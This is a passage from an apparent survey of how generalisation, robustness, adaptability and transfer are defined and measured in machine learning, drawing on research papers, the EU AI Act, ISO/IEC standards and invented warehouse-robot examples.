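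- Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. People are the main example.

Chollet also proposed a measure of how hard a test is. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required score on the test, and S₀ the shortest program that gets the best possible score in training. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | S₀) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given S₀. Then

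generalisation difficulty = H(S | S₀) / H(S).

If S is 1,000 bits long and 100 bits are enough to produce it from S₀, the difficulty is 0.1. In the original CoinRun levels, a program could win by running right and dodging obstacles, so S₀ presumably contains no instructions for finding the coin. A program needs those instructions only when the coin is moved, so levels with a moved coin are a harder test in Chollet's sense than new levels with the coin in its usual place, although both are unseen. Evaluators can only estimate this difficulty, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task.

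The competition organiser ARC Prize still uses the definition of intelligence from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Its *ARC-AGI* page quotes the definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of prior knowledge, experience and generalisation difficulty. This is close to Taylor and Stone's time to threshold, but it also counts prior knowledge against the system, which most of the transfer experiments in their survey did not do.

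Chollet's second grade, local generalisation, includes both success on new cases from a known distribution and tolerance of disturbances that the designer anticipated. In Tsipras and colleagues' model of cats and dogs, a classifier that is highly accurate on new animals fails under a small attack, even one that the designer anticipated. Such a classifier is hard to grade because it meets only the first condition.

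A system's grade can also depend on what its designers anticipated. If a robot copes with a wet floor, that is evidence of flexibility if nobody foresaw the problem, but only of robustness if its designers had planned for it. This distinction suits Chollet's purpose, because planning for a problem is the designers' achievement and not the robot's. It is less useful to a warehouse manager who wants to know whether the robot will fall over.

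### Robustness as stability under a stated change

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, did not grade systems. They asked what the many uses of "robustness" in machine learning have in common, and answered that something stays stable while something else changes. Their definition has four parts:

- The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy.
- The modifier is whatever changes, such as the machine that takes the X-rays.
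- The domain is the set of changes under consideration.
- The tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target.

The target T is robust to the modifier M if, for every m in the domain,

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α,

where d measures the distance between two values of the target and α is the tolerance. The expression do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m, as opposed to merely finding it there. Suppose a model detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and hospitals with newer machines also have younger patients. Comparing the hospitals would mix the effects of machine and age, but changing only the machine would separate them. Nobody has to carry out the change, as long as the target would have stayed stable if they had.

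Suppose the model is right 92% of the time on the machine used in training, and 91%, 90% and 86% of the time on three others. If the hospital tolerates a loss of at most three percentage points, the model is not robust, because it loses six points on the last machine. It becomes robust if the hospital accepts a loss of six points or agrees never to use that machine. If the hospital uses it at all, how often makes no difference, because every state in the domain counts equally. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with estimates of uncertainty, which give likely states more weight. Their criterion depends on the worst result across machines, even though each accuracy figure is an average over patients.

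The target of robustness can be accuracy, a model's individual predictions, or the explanations that developers produce for those predictions. Stability in predictions or explanations is not always desirable. Freiesleben and Grote mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision. Experimenters found that some of these maps were bad explanations because they were robust to changes in the model and hardly depended on its details.

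### A model that is equally bad everywhere

Freiesleben and Grote also claim that ordinary generalisation, meaning low error on new data from the training distribution, is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A model that tosses a coin for each X-ray is a counterexample. It is right half the time on every machine, in every hospital and at every stage of an epidemic. Because its accuracy never changes, it meets their definition of robustness at any tolerance, but its error is too high for it to count as generalising.

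They answer that robustness is relative to the model's performance under training conditions. A model that fits its training data poorly will probably also do poorly after a shift, and for such a model "robustness is the least of its problems". They accept that the concept applies to any model, but think that analysing robustness is only worthwhile once a model generalises well enough. This is good advice, but it is weaker than the original claim because it makes generalisation a condition for asking about robustness rather than for having it. Tibo and colleagues accepted more directly that a classifier that labels every input a cat is robust.

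Requiring a minimum level of generalisation only partly solves the problem. Suppose model A is 95% accurate in training conditions and 85% accurate on the worst machine, while model B is 80% and 78% accurate. With a tolerance of a five-point drop, B is robust and A is not, although A is at least five points more accurate than B on every machine. A hospital that chose on robustness alone would buy B, the less accurate model.

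Improvements cause a similar difficulty because the formula uses a distance, which treats gains and losses alike. The win rate of Zhang, Chen and colleagues' ADAPT method rose by 14.5 points when the numbers of predators and prey both doubled, so with a tolerance of ten points, ADAPT would not count as robust to team size. An evaluator could decide to count only losses, but the formula does not do this.

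### Whether robustness is more than generalisation

Freiesleben and Grote argue that the field needs separate words for robustness and generalisation. Ordinary generalisation assumes that conditions stay the same, whereas robustness is about what happens when they change.

They also distinguish robustness from extrapolation, which is prediction outside the range of the training data. Extrapolation assumes that the relationship between the inputs and the right answer has not changed, but robustness covers cases where it has. For example, a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and these symptoms were less common among infected people. An evaluator can still measure how much accuracy a model trained on 2020 data lost as a result.

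The closest alternative is out-of-distribution generalisation, or performance on data from a different distribution. Freiesleben and Grote object that people who use this term rarely specify which distribution they mean or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. That is often true, but the problem is how people use the term, not the concept itself. In Kirk and colleagues' formalism, for instance, the training and test contexts are explicit, and anyone can add a limit on the acceptable drop.

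A better argument is that generalisation concerns only performance, while robustness can concern anything. In Carvalho and colleagues' argument, a classifier makes the same number of mistakes after a shift but on different images, so its accuracy is perfectly robust even though its predictions are not.

Freiesleben and Grote add that robustness is a causal concept. If evaluators know that changing the X-ray machine caused the drop in performance, developers know what to fix and could perhaps do so by varying the background of the training images. But a generalisation test that changed one thing at a time would provide the same information, so the argument supports controlled tests more than it supports treating robustness as a separate concept.

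The definition of robustness is broad enough to stretch to scalability, with training time as the target and the number of robots as the modifier. In the invented warehouse example, going from four robots to sixteen added 60 hours of training for Q and 990 for P. With a tolerance of 50 hours, neither is robust, so a pass-or-fail verdict hides the difference a buyer most needs to know. Transfer also fits the definition poorly, because it requires a comparison with a learner that starts from scratch.

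### Adaptability as an overlap

Hu, Hady and colleagues proposed "adaptability" as a new umbrella term in their review of multi-agent learning, which is the source of the five questions about what changes and how to score it. The review exists in two substantially different versions. A diagram in the July 2025 version placed adaptability where three properties overlap: scalability, robustness, and generalisation or transferability.

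Defining a term as an overlap is demanding, because a method must have all the properties at once. A warehouse with four robots and no plans to buy more does not need scalability, yet a method that suited it perfectly would fall outside the overlap if it could not train a hundred robots. The diagram also grouped generalisation and transferability together, although the invented learners P and Q can rank differently on the two. The overlap also had no agreed definition, because the three properties had none.

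The July version was also unclear about how much extra training a policy could receive and still count as adaptable. It defined policy adaptability as generalising to related tasks, roles or forms of coordination without retraining, but elsewhere it allowed "minimal adjustment" and included methods that keep learning as new tasks arrive.

### Adaptability as a map of stated shifts

In the revised version, which cites work from 2026, Hu and colleagues use adaptability to organise claims about what happens when an assumption fails. They previously treated it as something every algorithm should have in every setting. A claim of adaptability now has to name the assumption that no longer holds. Designers often assume, for example, that the number of agents is fixed, that agents can pool information, that they all act simultaneously, and that their partners are familiar.

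The revision keeps three dimensions from the earlier version, but defines them by what evaluators are judging:

- Learning adaptability concerns whether a way of training still works under different assumptions, such as a larger team or no central computer. The designer trains a new policy for each condition.
- Policy adaptability concerns whether a policy that has already been trained can be reused or adjusted when conditions change at deployment.
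- Scenario-driven adaptability concerns the test, and whether it changes conditions in a controlled way that helps evaluators find the cause of a failure.

Yang, Luo and colleagues' number game shows why learning adaptability and policy adaptability need separate names. Their mean-field method trained teams of 1,000 successfully, so it has learning adaptability with respect to team size. It lacks policy adaptability to the same change, because a policy trained with 100 agents would receive almost no reward in a team of 1,000. Under the July version, one could correctly have called the method either scalable or not scalable.

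For policies, the revision also requires evaluators to state how much adaptation was needed, at one of four levels: fixed parameters, extra inputs, further training or a new policy. This separates results that earlier papers often described with the same words. UPDeT's win rate in battles larger than those it trained on is a result for fixed parameters, while its saving in training steps is a result for further training, and neither can be used to predict the other.

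The levels describe the kind of adjustment but not the amount. In the invented warehouse, the winner on the new task depends on the hours of practice, so an evaluator who reported only the level "further training" could still determine the winner by choosing the hours. ADAPT is hard to place because its fixed parameters put it at the level with the least adjustment, but it needs more computation per decision than a single shared policy.

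### A protocol for testing

Hu and colleagues want evaluators to state, for each test, the source and target conditions, the assumption that changes, the factors that stay fixed, the adjustment allowed and the measure of success. They also want evaluators to report how the agents failed, not just how often.

Much of their advice is about changing one thing at a time. To test the effect of team size, evaluators can go from three agents to five and then eight. To test the effect of variety, they can start with one type of unit in StarCraft, then add a second and a third. In both cases the goal should stay the same, and each part of the policy's input should keep its meaning. Otherwise a policy may fail because the number that used to show an enemy's health now shows its position, rather than because the team changed size.

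When agents learn a series of tasks, evaluators should measure two kinds of transfer. Forward transfer is the gain on later tasks from learning earlier ones, and backward transfer, in the review's usage, is how well the agents retain earlier skills. A robot that learns the frozen-goods rule quickly but forgets how to recharge has good forward transfer and poor backward transfer.

Policies that learn from recorded data need a slightly different test. A policy might learn from recordings of battles with three and with eight marines, then play with five. Evaluators should report which recordings it learned from and how much live practice it had, since it might succeed only because the recordings already contained most of the test situations.

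Hu and colleagues recommend that tests with new partners use tasks with several workable conventions, varied partners not seen in training, and limited communication. The lever game has several conventions and allows no communication, so it can expose agents that have only memorised their training partners' habits.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues' meeting game, which varied partners and places separately, fits this protocol, while Jing and colleagues' test in new kitchens does not. Even under this protocol, an evaluator cannot hold a partner's behaviour fixed when the partner adapts to the agent during the test, as people seem to have done in Carroll and colleagues' experiment.

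### What stays informal

Both versions rate families of learning methods by judgement. The July table covered nine families and seven conditions, and marked each combination as suitable, partly suitable or incompatible. "Suitable" means that a method can run under a condition, whether or not it performs well there. Independent learning, where each agent learns separately, was the only family marked suitable for all seven conditions, although independent learners did badly in Rashid and colleagues' StarCraft battles.

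The marks also did not fully match the text. Hu and colleagues wrote that independent and networked methods offer the most flexibility for distributed training and for agents that act at different times, but their table marked networked methods as incompatible with acting at different times. A table built from experiments would have needed a common task, a score and a threshold for each mark. The revision calls for that information in new tests but does not provide it for its own ratings.

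The ten language-model benchmarks in the review's list of test environments have at most eight agents, while *Agensh* used up to 1,024. A vocabulary can describe a change from eight agents to a thousand even if no standard test measures it.

### Law and official standards

Legal and technical definitions matter in practice because developers may have to show that they meet them. The European Union's AI Act requires robustness in "high-risk" systems, which include some used in recruitment. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, in a copy from April 2026, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. The article does not define robustness. It requires developers to declare levels of accuracy to users, but not levels of robustness, and it leaves measurement methods to future work that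 the Commission is to encourage.

The article indicates that lawmakers intended systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, especially when it interacts with people or other systems. Developers may achieve robustness through backups or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after its release, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

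Adversarial examples, the main subject of robustness research on image classifiers, appear in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. If a delivery robot misreads a sign because of glare, the problem seems to belong under robustness, but the same mistake caused by a vandal's sticker belongs under cybersecurity. The separation is reasonable for a lawmaker because a vandal, unlike glare, can respond to a defence. But a developer who reports high "robust accuracy" in Mądry and colleagues' sense has provided evidence mainly about the cybersecurity requirement.

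The wording may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (May 2026) proposes amendments to the Act meant to simplify how its rules take effect.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish the main international standards. Their standard on the quality of AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its level of correctness "under any circumstances". These include unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, outside interference, and environmental conditions "encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability". The standard therefore places generalisation within robustness, whereas Chollet treated generalisation as the larger category. The definition is also circular, because it refers to reliability and the standard classifies robustness as a part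 of reliability.

No useful system can meet the definition in full. Suppose that winter reverses every answer about which parcels will be late. A fixed rule that is 95% correct in summer is then 5% correct in winter, and the only rules that maintain their performance are right half the time in both seasons. Freiesleben and Grote argue more generally that every model does badly under some conditions, so a domain of all possible changes makes little sense. The standard refers to a "degree" of robustness, but the definition does not specify how to combine performance under many circumstances into one figure.

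A draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines a narrower term, stability, as "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". This nearly matches Freiesleben and Grote's definition when the target is predictions and the tolerance is zero. An evaluator can test for stability because someone has to specify the perturbations first.

Standard 25059 defines adaptability separately, as the ability to acquire information from data or earlier actions and use it in later predictions. A system can qualify without changing its parameters, for example by switching between fixed classifiers as events unfold, so ADAPT, which switches between trained policies, probably qualifies too. ISO/IEC warn that more adaptability can do harm if a system reinforces its own uncertain decisions, which is close to the feedback loops that worried the EU's lawmakers.

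Whether a robot that stops when it detects a wet floor and calls a human driver counts as robust depends on the official definition used. Under Article 15, such a fail-safe plan is a recognised way to achieve robustness. Under standard 25059, the robot has not maintained its level of correctness, because it has stopped delivering. Freiesleben and Grote would first ask which target is meant to be robust, since wet floors reduce the number of deliveries but don't affect the number of accidents. The ISO/IEC (2024) draft on resilience also leaves room for this distinction, because under it people's requirements of a system may differ in adverse conditions.

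ISO lists a draft second edition of standard 25059 as the replacement for the 2023 edition. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026. The European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, still has a clause on robustness. Its list of main changes includes environmental sustainability and the quality of AI services, but no new definition of robustness.

### The proposals and the five questions

Only the revised review by Hu and colleagues asks evaluators to answer all five questions, and it leaves most of the answers to them.

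| Proposal | What do evaluators judge? | What changes? | When? | What adjustment may the system make? | How do they score success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | A system, allowing for what its developers built in | Cases, then whole tasks | After development | Learning, with experience counted as a cost | A grade of novelty, or efficiency in learning skills |
| Freiesleben and Grote | Any stated target, usually performance | A stated modifier within a stated domain | Before the point at which the target is measured | Not part of the definition | Pass if every change in the target is within the tolerance |
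| Hu and colleagues, July 2025 | Methods, policies and environments | Team size, tasks, partners and more | Training or deployment | "Minimal", without a limit | No common measure |
| Hu and colleagues, revised | A training method, a policy or a test | A named assumption, with other factors fixed | Stated for each test | One of four levels | Stated for each test |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | A high-risk system | Errors, faults and inconsistencies, with attacks treated separately | Throughout the system's life | Backups, fail-safes and controlled learning | An "appropriate level", without a measure |
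| ISO/IEC 25059 | An AI system | Any circumstances | Not stated | Treated separately, as adaptability | Degree to which correctness is maintained |

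## Adaptation after deployment: what a unified account has to specify

Hu and colleagues ask evaluators to state how far a policy may adjust when conditions change, but they do not model the adjustment. Three bodies of theory do. The first, Bayes-adaptive decision processes and meta-reinforcement learning, describes how quickly a policy can improve on a new task. The second, continual reinforcement learning, covers problems in which learning should never stop. The third, performative prediction, covers models that change the data they are judged on.

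### Learning a new task quickly

Suppose a robot arrives in an unfamiliar building. The main aisle earns 6 points per trip. A side aisle earns 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is permanently blocked, and the robot thinks it is 40% likely to be clear. The first trip down the side aisle earns 4 points on average, but afterwards the robot knows which aisle is better.

| Trips in the building | Trips that count | Always use the main aisle | Try the side aisle first |
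|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both | 12 | 11.6 |
| 2 | Only the second | 6 | 7.6 |
| 10 | All | 60 | 72.4 |

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process captures this trade-off by adding the agent's beliefs to the state. Here the belief is the probability that the side aisle is clear, which starts at 0.4 and becomes 0 or 1 after one visit. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a policy Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected return given both the state and the belief. Such a policy may do badly at first. In an example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Bayes-optimal racing driver brakes a few times early on to find out how slippery the track is, which makes the first race slower. Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic decision process has the same structure, and its uncertainty comes from limited training data.

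A Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute. If there are 20 side aisles, and the robot may know each one to be clear, know it to be blocked or not have tried it, there are about 3.5 billion states of knowledge. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, note that such a policy can be computed only for the smallest tasks, so they train a network to estimate the belief from experience and a policy to act on the estimate.

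Their method belongs to meta-reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to learn. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop turns experience of one task into a policy for that task. The outer loop adjusts the inner loop's parameters θ after seeing how well it does on many tasks. If the agent has H runs in each task and the first K are free practice, the aim is to

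maximise over θ the average over tasks of [total return in runs K + 1 to H].

If each trip counts as a run, K is 1 in the second row of the table and 0 in the others. The best behaviour depends on K and H, so a program trained with unscored practice may take risks that a customer would not want on the first day.

The inner loop can take different forms. In one method, MAML, it changes the policy's parameters by following the gradient of the return, and the outer loop finds starting parameters from which this works well. In another, RL², the inner loop is a network whose parameters stay fixed after training but whose memory changes at every step. Beck and colleagues compare the two approaches with the example of a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. A robot that relies on gradients might touch a hot stove several times before it has enough data to stop, while one with a trained memory might touch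 it only once. But if none of the training kitchens had a stove, the robot with the memory is unlikely ever to learn to cook on one, whereas the gradient-based robot could learn with enough practice. A method that adapts faster to familiar kinds of task may therefore adapt less well to unfamiliar ones.

### Learning without an end

Meta-reinforcement learning usually assumes that the task stays the same for H runs. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Informally, they call a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning.

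Their formal version treats an agent λ as any rule that gives the probabilities of its next action after each possible history. The designer chooses a set B of simpler agents, called the basis, such as all the policies that a particular network could represent. A learning rule picks a member of B after each history, and λ acts as that member would. The agent settles if, after some possible history h, it behaves like one fixed member b for ever:

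λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′.

A continual learning agent never settles, and a problem is continual if every optimal agent is of this kind.

Abel and colleagues illustrated the definition with ten small grid worlds. At each step, the current world had a 0.1% chance of being replaced by another, without any signal to the agent. One version of a standard algorithm kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, while the other gradually reduced its adjustments to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

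The definition depends heavily on the basis. A robot might have one gait for dry floors and another for wet floors. If the basis B contains only these two gaits and the floor keeps changing, the best robot never stops switching, so it is a continual learner. If B also contains the single policy "use the wet gait after a slip and the dry gait after a minute without one", a robot that follows it has settled on one policy, although it moves in exactly the same way. Abel and colleagues prove that a change of basis can turn almost any continual problem into one that is not continual. They reply that the basis is not arbitrary in practice, because designers have a particular network and a limited amount of computation. That is a good answer for a designer, but an outside evaluator who sees only the robot's movements cannot tell whether it is learning in this sense.

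Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems face continual problems. They list four sources of change: the agent's own actions, outside events, new goals and situations that never came up in training. They say an agent should keep learning if it still receives a reliable reward signal but either cannot represent the best policy or cannot find it with its resources. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to developers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its makers update it from users' reactions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours.

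One objection to adaptation after deployment is that a fixed policy is safer because people can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy may become unsafe as the world changes. Both points are valid, and testing remains a problem for a policy that keeps changing. If a safety test takes a day and developers replace the model every two hours, the tested version is out of use before the test ends. Behdin and colleagues therefore recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy. They also accept that regular retraining is a form of learning, but object that people usually still decide the timing and direction of updates.

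### When deployment changes the data

A model can also change its own environment without learning anything. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Its performative risk is

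PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data.

One of their mathematical examples, a biased coin, fits the bank well. Suppose half of the applicants belong to a riskier group. The bank forecasts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for this group and 0.5 − θ for the others. The true rates would be 0.7 and 0.3 if interest rates had no effect, but the forecasts change them to 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

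| Model | Forecast for riskier group | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable after retraining | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Lowest performative risk | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

If the bank repeatedly refits its model to the latest data, its forecast for the riskier group rises from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and approaches 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call the model at 75% performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. The model with the lowest performative risk instead exaggerates the risk of default, which drives the two groups further apart and makes defaults easier to predict. The bank's forecasts improve by this measure, but the riskier applicants default more often.

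Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data do not change too much in response to the model. Let ε measure how far the distribution moves when the parameters change, β how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ how strongly the loss curves upwards. If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value.

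If people or machines respond too strongly to a model's forecasts, retraining may never settle. Suppose robots avoid an aisle whenever the forecast probability of a jam is at least 50%, and otherwise crowd into it and cause a jam. A forecast of 0% produces a jam, so the retrained model forecasts 100%. The robots then stay away and there is no jam, so the next model forecasts 0% again. Every forecast has a squared error of 1, the maximum, whereas a permanent forecast of 50% would keep the aisle clear and have an error of 0.25.

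A stable model can also perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms reaches stability, namely all those whose average loss eventually gets as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A developer who sees that retraining no longer changes a model has therefore learned little about whether a different model would do better.

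### One function for four properties

The function below is an illustration made for this text, not an established measure. Let

F_x(e, n, c)

be the expected score of a team of n agents in environment e after c hours of practice there. The starting point x specifies the learning algorithm and whatever it has already learned, and F₀ is the score of a learner that starts from nothing. The four properties are then different ways of reading the same function. The last two columns apply them to P and Q, the two invented learners in the warehouse example.

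| Property | How to calculate it from F | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Average of F_x(e, n, 0) over new layouts e | 85 | 78 |
| Robustness | Minimum of F_x(e, n, 0) over an uncertainty set U | 30 | 65 |
| Transfer at once | F_x(e, n, 0) − F₀(e, n, 0) on a new task | 20 | 50 |
| Transfer after ten hours | F_x(e, n, 10) − F₀(e, n, 10) on the same task | 25 | 5 |
| Scalability | Growth in the hours c needed for F₀(e, n, c) to reach 75, from n = 4 to n = 16 | 100-fold | 4-fold |

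For scalability, F₀ refers to each algorithm's own untrained learner, and c is the whole of its training.

The notation alone does not make the property in one row imply the property in another. F could be high at c = 0 and barely rise with practice, or be high for four robots and low for sixteen. Such an implication requires an assumption that restricts F, as in Xu and Mannor's theorem, where the loss must stay nearly constant within each cell.

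One exception needs no such assumption. A minimum over U cannot exceed an average over U, so a worst-case score of 65 guarantees an average of at least 65, however often each disturbance occurs. The reverse is false, so P could score 85 on new layouts and still have a worst case of 30.

The function can also express combinations that have no standard name. For example, the minimum of F_x(e, 16, 10) over U is the worst score of a team of sixteen after ten hours of practice. A warehouse owner might care more about that figure than about any in the table.

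### Where the function breaks down

**Other agents respond.** F takes the environment e as given. If the people and robots around a policy react to it, e depends on x, and P and Q no longer face the same environment. P might look better because the agents around it have learned to get out of its way, as people did with self-play agents in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen experiments.

Comparisons in the real world have the same difficulty. Behdin and colleagues describe how the ride-hailing company Lyft tested a learning algorithm for matching drivers with passengers by switching between policies in the live service. Each match moves a driver, so the drivers' locations under one policy may depend on matches made under the other. An evaluator therefore has to state whether others stay fixed, react to the policy or go on learning, and how long they have had to react or learn. The timing matters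 because the bank's forecast for the riskier group, for example, was four points too low just after deployment and exactly right once retraining had settled.

A policy can adapt even with no practice (c = 0), although that setting was meant to describe a policy that does not adapt. An RL² network, for example, can learn a new task with fixed parameters, using only its memory. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a hypothesis that some networks run a learning algorithm internally while they process their recent experience. Beck and colleagues point out that the inner loop and the policy can be viewed together as one policy that depends on history. On that view, RL² never changes its policy, but if the inner loop is treated as separate from the policy, the policy changes at every step.

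The term "zero-shot" is ambiguous in the same way. *Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes an agent, not yet tested, that would watch a new partner's actions, infer its habits and adjust to them. The paper calls the first encounter zero-shot coordination, although the agent would be learning about its partner throughout.

Recent definitions of adaptation also draw the line in different places:

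- Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, study only adaptation through an agent's context, with its parameters fixed.
- *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) mostly sets such changes of behaviour aside and concentrates on changes to the learning system itself, including its architecture and its settings.
- *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) allows either the agent or its tools to be the thing that adapts.
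- *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) requires an agent to improve with experience and also to keep its earlier abilities.

An agent that learns a new task from its context but loses an old skill has adapted by Run and Ding's definition, but not by the one that also requires it to keep its earlier abilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, distinguish more usefully between adaptation stored in an agent's current context, in something external that it keeps, and in its parameters. *FINDER* (2026) describes a case of external storage, in which a research agent's parameters stay fixed while a written playbook of lessons grows, and each batch of work uses the latest version. Deleting the playbook removes what the agent has learned. A statement of the permitted adjustment should therefore include where the agent may store what it learns,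 how much experience it gets, and what the evaluator resets between runs.

The same cases show why an account must specify exactly what is being evaluated. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tested language-model agents as developers added tools, skills and other agents around them. Performance on earlier tasks could fall even when the model's parameters and stored information did not change. For example, a larger set of tools gives the agent more actions to choose from. An evaluator who considered only the model would have to treat it as unchanged, even when the agent performed worse.

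**Change may keep coming.** F describes one change followed by c hours of practice. Suppose instead that the warehouse keeps introducing new rules, and each one returns P to 20 orders an hour and Q to 50. Both then improve steadily for ten hours, to 80 and 60, and level off. If a new rule arrives every eight hours, P averages 44 orders an hour and Q averages 54. If rules arrive a week apart and the robots work around the clock, P averages 78 and Q averages 60. P overtakes Q six hours after each change, but it has the higher average only if the changes are more than 12.5 hours apart.

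Old experience can also mislead an agent. A robot that remembers last month's one-way system may drive the wrong way until it discards the memory, and may need the memory again if the old system comes back. Run and Ding argue that average return and tests on new tasks are not enough to establish that an agent adapts to such changes. They recommend measuring how it recovers after each change and how much outdated experience harms it, while varying how often changes occur and how easily the agent can observe them. A description of a shift should therefore include its timing and whether earlier conditions may recur.

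**Skill may persist while the goal changes.** On the new warehouse task, where frozen goods go last, P scores 20 before any practice. P may be moving slowly and getting lost, or it may be delivering quickly and skilfully in the old order, like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. F is 20 in both cases, but a manager would fix the two problems differently.

Sometimes the designers change the goal on purpose. Behdin and colleagues mention new regulations and new priorities, after which a policy that preserves its old behaviour is failing. Even a goal that stays the same needs to be explicit. They report that Cursor Tab came to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). That is a clear success if the goal is to interrupt developers less, but almost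 no change if the goal is for them to accept more code. The figures are also weak evidence for continual learning in particular, because they do not show how a model trained on the same user reactions and then frozen would have done.

### A common form of report

Hu and colleagues' protocol already covers the object, the shift and its timing, the permitted adjustment, and the measure of success. The failures above add the response of others and the goal, and the need for a comparison adds a baseline. For the warehouse, a complete statement might look like this:

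| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Object | Policy Q, including its stored maps but not the human dispatcher |
| Shift and timing | A new rule that frozen goods go last, introduced once, with layout and team size unchanged |
| Permitted adjustment | Ten hours of practice that may change parameters and maps, with nothing reset overnight |
| Criterion and baseline | Average correct orders per hour, against a learner that starts from nothing and has the same ten hours |
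| Response of others | Human packers may change their habits, and the other robots keep fixed policies |
| Goal to be preserved | Every order arrives complete and in the required sequence, and the robots can still do the old task |

An obvious objection to any unified account is that it will end in a single score, which would hide the differences it was meant to expose. Such scores exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a catalogue of measures, includes an "adaptability delta", which is an agent's performance with a few examples minus its performance with none. With ten hours of practice in place of the examples, the warehouse learners would score as follows:

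| Learner | At once | After ten hours | Adaptability delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Q | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Starting from nothing | 0 | 55 | 55 |

By this measure, a learner with no prior knowledge is far more adaptable than Q, although Q does better both before and after practice. The delta subtracts each learner's score before practice from its score afterwards, so a poor start increases it. Transfer compares different learners after equal practice, and by that comparison Q's gain is 5. Both subtractions are valid, but "adaptability" could mean either unless the evaluator names the baseline.

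The objection to a common score is therefore sound, but a common report format does not require a common score. Two evaluators can fill in the same six rows using different criteria, and a reader can still see where their tests differ. Hu and colleagues also reject a single universal criterion.

Some problems may not allow a full ranking of agents. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that continual learning has no separate test phase, because all past experience is training and all future experience is a test. They propose to judge an agent by its deviation regret. This compares, at each point in the agent's life, the return the agent can expect from then on with the return it could expect if it modified its policy in some systematic way, such as by always using one fixed policy. The agent is adapting well if the average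 advantage of every modification under consideration shrinks to zero. They concede that this measure does not rank agents, because agents that act differently end up in different situations, and low regret in easy situations is not obviously better than higher regret in hard ones.

That concession creates a problem, because a buyer has to choose one product and researchers use rankings to decide which methods to pursue. Bowling and Elelimy accept that public leaderboards may still have to use ordinary expected return. A standard form also does not prevent an evaluator from choosing flattering conditions.

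Reporting whole curves instead of single points would reduce both problems. If one learner is ahead at every practice time, in every environment and for every team size tested, readers can rank it first under those conditions without agreeing on how to weight them. At both practice times in the table, Q is ahead of the learner that starts from nothing. The curves for P and Q cross, so a buyer choosing between them has to supply more information, such as how often the rules will change.
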